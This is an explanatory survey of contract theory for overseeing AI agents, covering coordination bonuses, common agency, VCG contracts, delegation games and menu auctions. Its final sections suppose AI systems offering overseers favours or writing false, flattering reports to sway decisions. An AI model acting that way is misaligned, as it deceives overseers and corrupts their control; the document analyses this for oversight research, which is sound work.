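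The results of Segal's described so far assume that the agents settle on the equilibrium the overseer likes best. A more cautious overseer would judge a set of contracts by its worst equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes the same choice in a Russian tradition of control theory that developed separately. Researchers in that tradition assume benevolent agents by default and call the cautious alternative "guaranteed efficiency". In contract theory, the cautious approach leads to unique implementation, which means setting rewards so that the behaviour the overseer wants is the only equilibrium.

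To rule out "neither joins", the overseer must pay at least one agent enough to join alone, which is just over 4. The other agent sees this offer and knows the first will join, so it will accept just over 1. The total is just over 5, but the overseer gains only 4 when both join. Getting only one agent to join would cost 4 for a gain of 2. An overseer who insists on a unique equilibrium therefore makes no offers, which raises the total surplus from −4 to 0.

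Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studies the effects of prohibiting the principal from choosing among equilibria or from offering different contracts to different agents. Both prohibitions reduce total trade if agents are more eager to trade when others trade more, and otherwise have little or no effect. They also typically reduce inefficiency. On the platforms, an overseer who needed a unique equilibrium and had to pay both agents equally would pay a total of just over 8 instead of 5.

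*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) describes a general method for guaranteeing the equilibrium the principal wants. The principal ranks the agents and pays each one just enough to accept if everyone ranked before it accepts and everyone ranked after it refuses. When agents are more willing to join if others do, adding a tiny amount to each payment makes the wanted equilibrium the only one, whatever the ranking. The cheapest ranking is also the cheapest way to guarantee that equilibrium. When agents are less willing to join if others do, the guarantee costs almost nothing extra, because a payment that persuades an agent to join when everyone else has joined is more than enough when fewer have.

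When agents differ, the order in which they are persuaded affects the cost. In an example from Halac's lecture, a firm raises 2 units of capital from one investor and 1 unit from another. Each unit adds a third to the project's chance of success, and a safe investment elsewhere pays 10%. If the larger investor comes first, it must be willing to invest alone, with a two-thirds chance of success, so the firm has to promise it 15% if the project succeeds. The smaller investor then accepts 10%. The returns cost the firm 0.40 in total. In the reverse order, the smaller investor needs 30% and the larger one 10%, which costs 0.50. The larger investor gets the better rate simply because persuading it first costs the firm less.

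In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan finds the best order for a large class of games in which one common function tracks every agent's gain from switching, up to a weight that differs between agents. The principal should start with the lowest-weight agent and work upwards.

In divide and conquer, the generous payment to the first agent reassures the second only if the second knows about it. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when they are private and agents hold passive beliefs.

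All these schemes assume that the overseer can contract with everyone whose choices matter. Li (2026), *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, studies a case where it can't. Suppose joining costs an agent 4 while an outside competitor is active and 1 once the competitor withdraws, and the competitor withdraws only if the agent joins. An agent offered just over 1 joins if it expects the competitor to withdraw. If it expects the competitor to stay, it refuses, and the competitor stays. Li shows that multiple equilibria can therefore arise even between rivals, whereas in Segal's setting they arise only when agents reinforce one another's willingness to trade. An overseer whose agents work alongside other companies' agents may face this problem often.

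### Unequal bonuses for identical agents

On the platforms, the overseer can see who has joined, but under moral hazard it can pay only for results, which makes coordination more expensive. In the lecture *Incentives and Discrimination*, based on his 2004 paper of the same title, Winter (2024) considers a project in which each agent has one task and the project succeeds only if every task does.

Suppose two coding agents each write half of a program. Working carefully lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and guarantees that its half works. A carelessly written half works with probability 0.5. The overseer sees only whether the whole program runs, which happens with probability 0.25 if neither agent works carefully, 0.5 if one does, and 1 if both do.

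The overseer promises each agent a bonus of 2 if the program runs. If the other agent is careful, careful work earns $2 - 1 = 1$ and careless work earns $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so both working carefully is an equilibrium. If the other agent is careless, careless work earns 0.5 and careful work earns $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$, so both working carelessly is also an equilibrium.

To eliminate the equilibrium in which neither agent works carefully, the overseer must convince one agent to work carefully even if the other doesn't. That agent can raise the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.5, so it needs a bonus of just over $1/0.25 = 4$. The other agent can then count on a careful partner, so its own care raises the chance from 0.5 to 1, and a bonus of just over $1/0.5 = 2$ is enough.

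The cheapest reliable scheme pays one agent 4 and the other 2, even though the agents are identical. The higher bonus covers the risk that a partner will be careless. Once the agent receiving it is sure to work carefully, the other no longer faces this risk, so paying both agents 4 would waste 2. Either agent can receive the higher bonus.

The gap widens quickly in larger teams. With three such agents, the bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2, while 2 each would be enough if the agents trusted one another. Tiny differences in cost can decide which agent gets which bonus. If the three agents' costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the best bonuses are approximately 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, and the agent with the lowest cost gets the highest bonus.

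Winter proves that the cheapest reliable schemes pay every agent a different amount if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional working agent raises the chance of success by more than the one before. If each additional working agent adds less than the one before, a bonus large enough to motivate an agent whose colleagues are working is more than enough when they are idle, so the principal can pay everyone the same.

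The overseer has cheaper remedies if it can change how the agents work. Winter finds that sequential work costs less when later agents can see what earlier ones did. If the second coding agent has a bonus of just over 2 and can see whether the first was careful, it will copy the first agent's choice. The first agent therefore chooses between certain success and a 25% chance of success, so a bonus of just over $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$ is enough to make it careful. The total falls from 6 to about 3.33. A single agent that wrote both halves would be cheaper still, at about 2.67, because it would choose between doing all the work and doing none, with no partner to depend on.

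Communication between the agents could help as well. With bonuses of 2 each, an agent earns 1 if both are careful and 0.5 if both are careless, so two agents who can reach an agreement will choose to be careful. Winter shows that with increasing returns, low and equal bonuses suffice if no group of agents will stay in an equilibrium that it could jointly improve on. On the two platforms, the same ability to agree would lead the agents to refuse the overseer's offers. Whether an overseer should want its agents to talk therefore depends on which equilibrium they prefer. (Which one learning agents reach is a separate matter, discussed later.)

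### Keeping agents unsure of their rank

Marina Halac, Elliot Lipnowski and Daniel Rappoport showed in 2021 that the principal can lower the cost by keeping agents uncertain about their rank.

An overseer could use a ladder with many steps, pick two neighbouring steps at random, assign one agent to each by coin toss, and tell each agent only its own step. An agent on the bottom step gets a bonus of just over 4, so it works carefully whatever it expects the other to do. An agent on the second step thinks the other is equally likely to be on the first step, and therefore careful, or on the third. Even if an agent on the third step would be careless, careful work on the second raises the chance of success by either 0.5 or 0.25, with equal probability. The average gain is 0.375, so a bonus of just over $1/0.375 \approx 2.67$ is enough.

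An agent on the third step can now count on the second to work carefully, and the same reasoning applies to each higher step. On a long ladder the bottom step rarely comes up, so nearly everyone gets 2.67 and the total is close to 5.33 rather than 6. The identical agents are also treated nearly equally.

The saving comes from mixing the two risks. In Winter's scheme, one agent bears the whole risk of a careless partner, and the two bonuses, 4 and 2, average 3. An agent who might be in either position responds to the average effect of its work and needs a bonus of less than 3.

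The scheme fails if the agents can compare their contracts, which is easy for AI agents that share logs or a workspace. Yuan describes a trilemma between cost, fairness and transparency. Winter's contracts are expensive and unequal, while those of Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport rely on privacy and sometimes on lotteries. In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (2025), Yuan proposes that the agents first choose between two public messages. The bonuses can then be public and equal, and the principal pays nothing extra for strategic uncertainty. But Yuan has to make a stronger assumption about how the agents reason, which is that they repeatedly discard any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

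Uncertainty about the payoffs themselves can also make equal treatment optimal. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, a planner subsidises players who aren't sure what the payoffs are. The best subsidies that guarantee a single equilibrium are the same for identical players, and no player is paid enough to act regardless of the others. Intervening too aggressively might cause the coordination failure it was meant to prevent. Winter's sharp inequality thus depends partly on agents knowing the game exactly.

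### Seeing each agent's result

The coding agents need unequal bonuses only because the overseer sees one joint result. If it could test each half of the program separately, it could pay each agent just over 2 when its own half works. Careful work raises the chance that an agent's half works from 0.5 to 1, whatever the other agent does. The total bonus falls from 6 to 4, the bonuses are equal, and there is only one equilibrium.

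*Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) gives a general treatment of the case where each agent's action determines only its own result and the principal sees each result separately. She can then pay each agent for its own result alone, so there are no externalities between the agents and no problem of multiple equilibria, even though the results may be worth more to her together than apart. This would not hold if the agents could damage each other's work.

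What remains is a problem of computation. The principal still has to decide which actions to pay for, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of agents. Castiglioni and colleagues consider two cases:

- **Increasing returns.** In general, even finding a contract that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible profit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But if the agents' actions satisfy a regularity condition on how they affect results, an efficient algorithm finds the best contract exactly.
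- **Diminishing returns.** Finding a contract with a good share of the best profit is again NP-hard. An efficient algorithm can, however, secure about 63% of the reward that the best contract would produce, apart from a small loss. This is a weaker guarantee because it concerns the reward before the principal has paid the agents.

Separate results therefore solve the incentive problem more completely than the planning problem.

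### Randomised contracts

When the overseer can't separate the results, it may still gain from randomising. *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of contract for agents with any number of possible actions. Under a fixed contract, the overseer asks the agents for the same actions every time. Under a randomised contract, it draws a combination of actions at random, privately tells each agent its own action, and bases each agent's pay on the whole combination as well as the outcome.

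An example with a worker and an inspector shows why this can help. The worker's project is worth 10 to the overseer if it succeeds. Careful work costs the worker 1 and succeeds 40% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 20% of the time. An inspection costs the inspector 2 and reveals whether the worker was careful.

With a fixed contract, the overseer has three reasonable options:

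- It can accept careless work, which brings in 2 on average.
- It can pay the worker 5 for success, which is just enough to make careful work worthwhile. Careful work brings in 4, the bonus costs 2 on average, and the overseer keeps 2.
- It can always inspect, pay the worker 1 for careful work and the inspector 2, and keep 1.

The overseer could instead order an inspection one time in ten, without telling the worker when. It pays the worker 10 if an inspection finds careful work, and nothing otherwise. On average, careful work still earns the worker 1, which covers its cost, and inspections cost 0.2, so the overseer keeps 2.8. With one inspection in a hundred and a reward of 100, it keeps 2.98.

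There is no best contract in this example. The overseer can always inspect a little less often and offer a larger reward, so its profit approaches 3 without reaching it. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that an optimal randomised contract does not always exist, although an efficient algorithm can find one that comes as close as desired to the upper limit on profit. They also prove that in some games a randomised contract can earn the overseer any chosen multiple of what the best fixed contract earns.

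Randomising works with several agents because one agent's pay can depend on what another has been told to do. With a single agent, randomising brings no benefit in the basic model, because the agent responds only to its average pay for each result and the principal could promise that average instead.

For fixed contracts, Cacciamani and colleagues also measure how much the principal loses by dealing with separate agents. With a team of $n$ agents, she does at least as well as she would with a single agent who chose all the actions at $n$ times the cost, and no smaller factor would always be enough. Simple contracts that pay out shares of the value produced also come with a guarantee, which for two agents is at least half of the surplus that would be available if every action cost four times as much. This guarantee is useful when costs are low relative to the value of the work, but when costs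 are substantial, there may be no such surplus.

Both kinds of contract assume that agents follow a recommendation whenever no agent can gain by departing from it on its own, so neither rules out other equilibria. Randomised contracts also require agents to work out their average pay from a lottery they can't observe, and to believe that the overseer will pay a very large reward for a rare event. Cacciamani and colleagues consider fixed contracts easier to apply because some agents may be unwilling to take part in a lottery.

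## Theory: several principals and one agent (common agency)

In the models so far, one overseer designs every contract, however many agents there are. Under common agency, several principals share one agent. The agent's hidden actions are still a problem, but the principals also interfere with one another.

### The model, step by step

Bernheim and Whinston set up the game as follows:

1. Each principal announces a payment for every possible outcome. All of them do this at the same time, and a payment can be negative, in which case the agent pays the principal.
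2. The agent sees all the offers and adds them up. It then chooses an action, or declines to take part.
3. The principals observe the outcome, which depends partly on luck, but not the action. The payments follow from the outcome.

The principals are neutral towards risk, and the agent must accept all the offers or none.

To find the equilibria, Bernheim and Whinston imagine a principal changing its offer in two steps. It first cancels out the others' offers, then proposes a new total. Since payments can be negative, any principal can produce any total, so in equilibrium no principal can want to change it.

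Let $q$ be the principals' combined gain, $y_0$ the equilibrium total payment and $J$ the number of principals. A principal who changes the total to $y$ gets its own gain, plus the others' existing payments, minus $y$. Adding this up over all the principals gives

$$(q - y) + (J-1)(y_0 - y).$$

The equilibrium total and the action it induces must maximise the average of this expression. If the principals cooperated, they would maximise the average of $q - y$ alone. Separate principals therefore give too much weight to saving on pay, because each counts the whole saving as its own.

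### The main results and their conditions

In equilibrium, the principals together induce the agent's action at the lowest possible total cost. If a cheaper combined payment scheme would induce the same action, any one principal could adjust its own payments to produce that scheme and keep the savings. Bernheim and Whinston need almost no assumptions about the agent for this result. They call the payment scheme efficient, but they mean only that it induces the action at the lowest cost, and the action itself may be a poor one.

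The action itself matches the principals' joint choice in three cases:

- The agent is neutral towards risk.
- The agent would take the principals' jointly preferred action anyway, for flat pay.
- The agent doesn't care which action it takes.

In all three cases, principals who cooperated would lose nothing by being unable to see the agent's action. In other cases they would lose something, and Bernheim and Whinston prove that separate offers then fail to produce the joint choice, which adds a second loss. The proof assumes that the agent adjusts its action smoothly as its pay changes. If the agent has only a few possible actions, separate offers can still produce the joint choice, provided that it is much better than the alternatives.

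Risk neutrality guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists and that no group of principals could gain by abandoning it together, but not that every equilibrium is efficient. There is always an equilibrium in which the agent does nothing, because no principal has a reason to offer better terms when the others' terms are bad enough to drive the agent away.

Conflict among the principals is also not enough to cause a loss. If their gains always add up to the same total, they would jointly choose the cheapest action, and they can reach the same outcome by making separate offers.

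The theory doesn't predict how the principals divide the gains, since almost any division that leaves each of them willing to take part can occur. Bernheim and Whinston proved that an equilibrium in which a risk-averse agent works exists in some special cases, such as when the agent has just two possible actions. They couldn't prove this for other cases, but they found no counterexample.

### How incentives weaken as principals multiply

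Linear contracts make the loss easy to calculate. The agent's output is its effort $e$ plus noise with variance $s^2$. Effort costs the agent $ce^2/2$, and its risk aversion is $r$. There are $n$ principals, and principal $i$ gains $v_i$ per unit of effort, where the gains add up to 1. Principal $i$ offers the agent a fixed sum plus a bonus of $b_i$ per unit of output, and the bonuses add up to $B$.

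The agent exerts an effort of $B/c$, and bearing the risk costs it $rs^2B^2/2$. Principal $i$ can adjust its fixed sum to collect any surplus the agent has left, so it chooses its bonus to maximise what it and the agent get between them. Writing $B_{-i}$ for the other principals' bonuses, this is

$$(v_i + B_{-i})\frac{B}{c} - \frac{B^2}{2c} - \frac{rs^2B^2}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

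$$v_i - b_i = rcs^2B.$$

Adding this up over all $n$ principals gives $1 - B = n\,rcs^2B$, and therefore

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + n\,rcs^2}.$$

The table gives the total bonus for different values of $rcs^2$.

| Number of principals | $rcs^2 = 0$ | $rcs^2 = 0.1$ | $rcs^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.77 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1/6 |

This happens because each principal ignores the others' losses. Suppose there are three equal principals, with $c = 1$ and $rs^2 = 1$. Together they would choose a total bonus of 1/2, so each would pay 1/6 per unit and keep the remaining 1/6 of its gain. If one principal cuts its bonus by a small amount $\delta$, it saves $\delta/2$ on existing output and loses $\delta/6$ from the agent's lower effort, for a net gain of $\delta/3$. The fixed sums can stay the same, since the agent's savings in effort and risk make up for its lower pay.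 The other two principals lose $\delta/6$ each. All three have the same incentive, so they keep cutting until the total falls to 1/4, which reduces the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.19.

Adding a second principal weakens incentives as much as doubling the agent's risk aversion would. Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, traces this two-principal result to an unpublished 1988 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Dixit (1997), in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, arrived at the general version independently and used it to explain why government agencies tend to offer weak incentives.

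Bernheim and Whinston find too little effort with contracts of any shape, not only linear ones, as long as getting more effort means adding most to the pay for outcomes that already pay well. Zuo extends the case for linear contracts to several principals who know only average results, showing that any set of contracts can be replaced by linear ones, each with a fixed sum, that improve every principal's worst case. The agent in that model doesn't mind risk, though, so the theorem supports linear contracts but not the formula above.

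When $r = 0$, each principal sets $b_i = v_i$, which means that it hands its whole gain per unit to the agent. It can profit only by charging the agent a fixed fee. Suppose fees are impossible and each principal can offer only a share of output. With equal gains, each now chooses its bonus to maximise $(v_i - b_i)B/c$, so $v_i - b_i = B$, and the total is

$$B = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

That is again 1/2 for one principal, 1/4 for three and 1/6 for five, even though everyone is risk-neutral. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) find the same weakness in a model of interest groups that try to influence a policymaker's effort on a reform. If payments are unrestricted, competition between the groups is efficient, but the policymaker has to pay any group that the reform hurts. If payments can't be negative, the only equilibrium is inefficient.

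### Several tasks

Suppose one client wants an agent to work fast and another wants it to be accurate. Each client gains 1 per unit of output on its own task and nothing from the other's. Both clients can see the results of both tasks, the luck on the two tasks is unrelated, and $rcs^2 = 1$ for each task. For now, effort on one task doesn't make the other harder.

The condition $v_i - b_i = rcs^2B$ now applies to each task separately. For speed, $v_i$ is 1 for the speed client and 0 for the accuracy client. The total bonus for speed is 1/3. The speed client pays 2/3 and the accuracy client pays $-1/3$, which means it charges the agent 1/3 for each unit of speed.

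The accuracy client does this even though speed does it no harm. Its charge insures the agent against some of the luck in the speed task and diverts part of the speed client's bonus to the accuracy client. The speed client does the same on the accuracy task. With five such clients, each would offer 5/6 for its own task, the other four would each take back 1/6, and the agent would again keep 1/6.

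If each client saw only its own task's result, neither could penalise the other's result. Bentz explains that this removes the distortion when the tasks are independent, but creates a new one when they compete for the agent's effort. The table compares the cases with $r = s^2 = 1$. The effort cost is $(e_1^2 + e_2^2)/2$ for independent tasks, plus $e_1e_2/2$ for competing ones.

| Total bonus per task | Independent tasks | Competing tasks |
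|---|---|---|
| Clients choose together | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clients choose separately, each seeing only its own result | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Clients choose separately, each seeing both results | 0.33 | 0.25 |

When the tasks compete for the agent's effort and each client sees only the results of its own task, both clients raise their bonuses to draw effort away from each other, and incentives end up too strong. If effort on one task made the other easier, each client would rely on the other's bonus, and incentives would be too weak. Whether clients should see each other's results therefore depends on how the tasks interact, and hiding the results can replace one distortion with another.

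### Why principals need menus

Sometimes the principals also don't know the agent's costs or abilities, or other characteristics that economists call its type. A single principal can handle this by asking the agent to report its type and promising a deal for each possible report. No more elaborate arrangement would serve the principal better, a result called the revelation principle, so economists usually consider only deals that make honest reporting worthwhile for the agent.

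With several principals, the deal an agent wants from one of them also depends on what the others offer. For example, suppose the principals are two sellers and the agent is a customer who wants two units and values each at 10. Each seller's first unit costs it 4 and its second 6. Each seller offers one unit for 6 or two for 12, and the customer buys one from each.

Neither seller can gain by changing its offers. If one raises its price for a single unit, the customer can buy both units from the other for 12. If it tries to sell both units, it can charge no more than 12, which leaves a profit of 2, the same as it makes on one unit at 6. Each seller's two-unit offer keeps the other's price down even though the customer doesn't accept it. If one seller withdrew that offer, the other could raise its single-unit price to just under 10 and still make the sale.

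The customer in this example has only one possible type, so a seller who promised one deal per reported type could offer only one deal and could not include the unused one. Michael Peters in 2001, and David Martimort and Lars Stole in 2002, showed that principals can reach any equilibrium outcome of more complicated contracts by each offering a menu of deals from which the agent picks. Pavan and Calzolari, in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, preserve much of the older method by having the agent also report the deals it is making elsewhere. Their simpler version misses some equilibria, while an enriched version captures them all but is more complex.

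Each principal's best menu depends on all the others, so knowing that menus are enough doesn't settle which menus to expect. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) breaks the problem into one-principal problems. For each deal a principal might offer, it works out the best total the agent could reach by combining that deal with the rivals' menus. This makes the rivals' offers part of the agent's preferences, so standard one-principal methods apply. The solutions still have to fit together. When the agent is indifferent between two combinations of deals, it must break the tie in every principal's favour at once, which isn't always possible.

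In one of Feng's applications, one principal offers a short list of regimes and the other gives the agent full discretion within whichever regime it picks. He compares this to a federal regulator that sets the framework and state agencies that adapt it locally.

The method uses the smallest possible menus, so it misses equilibria that depend on unused offers, such as the sellers' offer of two units. Feng also has to place substantial restrictions on how the agent chooses if principals care about the agent's deals with others, and not only about their own deals and the agent's type. This would apply to a developer and a deployer who both care about everything an AI system does.

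### Charging principals for their effect on others

VCG contracts are meant to make separate principals choose efficiently. They are named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed the same idea for auctions and public decisions. *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) adapts them to hidden actions, assuming that the agent is risk-neutral and that no principal can charge it money.

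They first show how badly ordinary offers can turn out. In one example, 100 principals would each gain 1 from an action that costs the agent nothing. Two others each want a different action, worth slightly more than 1 to them, and they bid against each other until the agent would earn 1 after its costs. The 100 offer nothing. This is an equilibrium because any one of them, acting alone, would have to offer its entire gain to change the agent's choice. The equilibrium produces a surplus of 1 when 100 was available.

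As the number of principals grows, the worst equilibrium can therefore waste nearly all of the possible surplus. Alon and colleagues also show that even the best equilibrium can lose about half, but their example has only one principal, so that loss comes from hidden action and non-negative pay rather than from common agency.

Under a VCG contract, each principal reports what every outcome is worth to it. A common rule then sets the payments so that the agent prefers the action with the highest total reported value after costs. In the standard version, each principal pays on average whatever its participation costs everyone else. If $W$ is the total value after costs, counting principal $i$ at its true value and the others at their reported values, principal $i$'s average payoff is

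$$W - h_i,$$

where $h_i$ depends only on the others' reports. The principal can't influence $h_i$, so it does best by helping to make $W$ as large as possible, which it achieves by reporting truthfully. Alon and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the possible valuations, no other kind of contract always gets both honest reports and the best action.

The difficulty is paying the agent enough without driving principals away. Suppose an agent can idle for free and produce a good result half the time, or work at a cost of 1 and produce it every time. Working raises the chance of success by a half, so the agent will work only if it is paid at least 2 for success. But for principals to report honestly, one who asks for work must pay only 1 more on average than one who settles for idling. A principal who puts no value on success won't take part if it has to pay anything, so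 principals who settle for idling must pay nothing. Those who ask for work therefore pay only 1, which is less than the 2 the agent needs.

If the rule charged 2 for work instead, a principal that values success at 3 would net 1 when the agent works but 1.5 when it idles. That principal would understate how much it values success, even though work is worth more overall.

Alon and colleagues prove that this clash is unavoidable in some settings, even with a single principal. In other settings a suitable contract exists, and they provide efficient algorithms that check whether there is one and calculate the payments. Their scheme also needs a central party that knows the agent's possible actions, what each costs and how likely each is to succeed. They have in mind platforms such as online labour markets, which already control how clients pay.

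### One AI system with several principals

An AI system's developer, deployer and users are separate principals in the economists' sense only if each controls some of the system's rewards and sets them to serve its own goals.

Many training runs use several reward models, programs that score outputs for qualities such as helpfulness or safety. If one laboratory adds up the scores using weights it chooses, it is a single principal, even when the scores conflict. It may choose the weights badly, but it considers all the qualities together. Common agency arises when separate teams control their own reward terms and each team answers only for its own quality. If faster outputs are less accurate, an accuracy team then has a reason to penalise speed, regardless of the effect on the speed team.

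Dixit's formula doesn't carry over so easily. It relies on principals who save money by offering less, whereas a team that scales up a reward term usually pays nothing for doing so. Suppose one team wants answers of 200 words and another wants 600, and they penalise the squared distance from their targets with weights $a$ and $b$. The length that scores best is

$$\frac{200a + 600b}{a + b}.$$

With equal weights, the length is 400 words. If the second team triples its weight, the length rises to 500, and the first team can respond by raising its own weight. Unless someone imposes a limit, neither team has a reason to stop. The danger here is a contest over weights rather than the weak incentives that the formula predicts.

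Two other parts of the formula, the agent's aversion to risk and the fixed fee, may also be missing in training. Trained agents may have no aversion to risk. A fixed fee adds the same constant to every reward, which has no effect if the training program subtracts the group's average, as it does in Code-A1.

The order of moves also differs, because Bernheim and Whinston's principals make their offers simultaneously. A deployer that trains a model further does so after the developer has finished, and can directly target whatever it dislikes. Users fit the theory poorly because one person's rating among millions barely affects training. Most users therefore have little to gain from rating strategically, though a company that supplies many ratings might benefit.

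The model fits best when the principals pay the agent money. If several client companies pay one supplier according to its AI agent's results, the supplier is a common agent in the ordinary sense and will direct the AI agent's effort towards the highest total payment.

Bernheim and Whinston propose two remedies. An outsider can make payments to the principals that depend on the outcome, so that each takes account of the others' interests. Alternatively, the principals can make their offers to a risk-neutral intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. A developer acts roughly like this intermediary when it collects everyone's feedback and trains the system on one combined reward. But the second remedy works only if the principals can't also deal with the agent directly, so it fails once a deployer can retrain the model itself.

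### Many principals and many agents

In 2003, Andrea Prat and Aldo Rustichini modeled several principals dealing with several agents. Each principal promises each agent a payment that depends on that agent's action, and everyone can see the actions. Under these conditions, an efficient equilibrium always exists if there is only one agent, but may not if there are several.

Suppose a developer gains 3 if two reviewing agents both approve a product, and a rival gains 2 if at least one objects. Reviewing costs nothing, so two approvals give the largest total gain. But the rival needs only one objection and will pay up to 2 for it. To secure both approvals, the developer must therefore promise each agent at least 2, or 4 in all, which is more than the 3 it would gain. If one agent made both decisions, the developer could secure approval for 2. With two agents, there is no equilibrium in definite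 offers.

Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood studied a different arrangement in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). Each principal hands its decisions to its own agent, and the agents interact. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood distinguish failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. They divide each kind into a problem of alignment and a problem of capability, which gives four measures.

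| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How well an agent pursues its own preferences |
| **Cooperation** | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How well the agents do as a group |

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood show, with proofs and experiments, how the four measures determine the principals' welfare. They also show how to estimate the measures from limited observations of the agents' behaviour.

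A simple case shows why control alone isn't enough. Two companies' agents share a computing cluster. If both use it moderately, each company gets 3. If only one uses it heavily, its company gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both use it heavily, each company gets 1. Agents that want exactly what their companies want, and pursue it competently, will both use the cluster heavily, because that is better for each company whatever the other agent does. The companies then get a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get from moderate use. Better cooperation between these agents would help the companies, but it could hurt them if the agents had other aims. For example, if both agents preferred to leave the cluster idle, cooperation would make them better at doing that.

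## Theory: agents that influence the overseer or collude

In the models so far, the overseer sets rewards and the agents respond. But agents can also try to change what the overseer does. They may offer it something in return for the decision they prefer, spend effort impressing it, choose what to tell it, or make secret deals with one another.

### Bidding for a decision

In a menu auction, each bidder states how much it would pay for each option open to a decision-maker, who picks one option and collects all the offers for it. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, used the idea to study government contracts, lobbying and bribery. The bidders can see what the decision-maker chose, so there is no hidden action, unlike in common agency under moral hazard. In the basic version, offers can't be negative.

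The table uses one of their examples. Each cell shows what a plan is worth to a bidder, then what the bidder offers for it. Many other sets of offers also fit the theory.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Total value | Total offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 10, 1 | 10, 2 | 10, 9 | 30 | 12 |
| **Plan B** | 16, 7 | 13, 5 | 0, 0 | 29 | 12 |
| **Plan C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 13, 12 | 13 | 12 |

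Every plan gives the decision-maker 12. In equilibrium, the decision-maker breaks the tie by choosing plan A, which has the highest total value. The bidders keep 9, 8 and 1.

These offers are "truthful", meaning each bidder would keep the same amount from any plan it offers to pay for. Bidder 1 keeps 9 under plan A (10 − 1) and under plan B (16 − 7). It offers nothing for plan C because that plan is worth less than 9 to it. Plan A is worth 30 in total and the bidders keep 18 of that, so they offer 12. For any other plan, truthful bidders offer at least its total value minus 18, so a plan worth more than 30 would attract more than 12 and the decision-maker would choose it. If the decision-maker has its own preferences, they also count towards the total.

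Some equilibria also have untruthful offers. Suppose nobody bids on plan A, bidder 2 offers 13 for plan B, and bidder 3 offers 13 for plan C. The decision-maker picks plan B, and no bidder can profitably change this alone, since getting plan A would cost a bidder over 13 and bring only 10. But if bidders 2 and 3 can talk, they can offer 7 each for plan A and keep 3 each. Bernheim and Whinston prove that the payoffs that remain stable when bidders can talk are exactly those from truthful offers. They also show that a bidder always has a truthful offer among its best responses.

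Now suppose bidder 3 can't bid. Plan A is worth 20 to the remaining bidders and plan B is worth 29, so the decision-maker picks plan B and bidder 3 loses the 10 it would have had from plan A. The decision-maker also loses, because its income comes from conflict among the bidders. Bidders 1 and 2 both prefer plan B, so neither needs to outbid the other, and truthful offers fall from 12 to 0.

In Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, the decision-maker is a government that sets trade policy and cares about both campaign contributions and voters' welfare. Suppose it values a unit of anyone's welfare as much as $a$ units of contributions. With truthful offers, its choice maximises

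$$(1+a)\sum_{\text{bidders}} W_i + a\sum_{\text{others}} W_j,$$

where $W$ is a person's or group's welfare before contributions. Those who can't bid still count, but only through the government's concern for them. In the example without bidder 3, plan A beats plan B only if $20(1+a) + 10a > 29(1+a)$, or $a > 9$. The decision-maker would have to care more than nine times as much about welfare as about payments to choose the plan that is best for everyone together.

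A bidder also has more influence when each unit it gives up is worth more to the decision-maker. If everyone can bid but each unit that bidder 1 gives up is worth 2 to the decision-maker, bidder 1's values count double. Plan A then scores 40 and plan B scores 45, so plan B wins.

### What an AI system could offer

AI systems usually have no money to offer an overseer, but they could offer favors instead. A system might work harder on the overseer's projects, produce more useful output, or write reports that make the overseer look good to its own superiors. Ko's *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* extends the theory to bidders with limited budgets and to transfers whose value to the receiver may differ from what the giver gives up. Truthful equilibria still withstand joint deviations by the bidders, so the theory doesn't depend on cash.

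It depends on the bidders caring what the overseer decides and varying their behaviour accordingly. The overseer must also know the menu. A system that works equally hard whatever the overseer decides isn't bidding, even if its work is valuable.

The theory fits favourable reports least well. Extra work is a real benefit to the overseer, so it belongs in the total, but a false report takes the system almost no effort and may give the overseer nothing. Suppose bidder 1 could, with no effort, make plan B look worth 2 more to the decision-maker. Plan B would then appear to bring in 14 rather than 12, and the decision-maker would choose it. The result that truthful bidding leads to the best plan doesn't cover this case, because "truthful" describes how a bidder's prices relate to its preferences, not whether its claims are accurate.

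The result is also weaker when the decision-maker's effort is hidden. In Lefebvre and Martimort's reform model, the groups' offers stop reflecting their preferences once payments can't be negative. Finally, an overseer can change the bidders' behaviour by training them, which a politician can't do with lobbyists.

### Effort spent on looking good

Agents can also sway an overseer without offering it anything, by making themselves look better. The economist Paul Milgrom called this "influence activities" in a 1988 paper on employment. Employees spend time this way when a manager has discretion over decisions that affect them, such as who gets a promotion.

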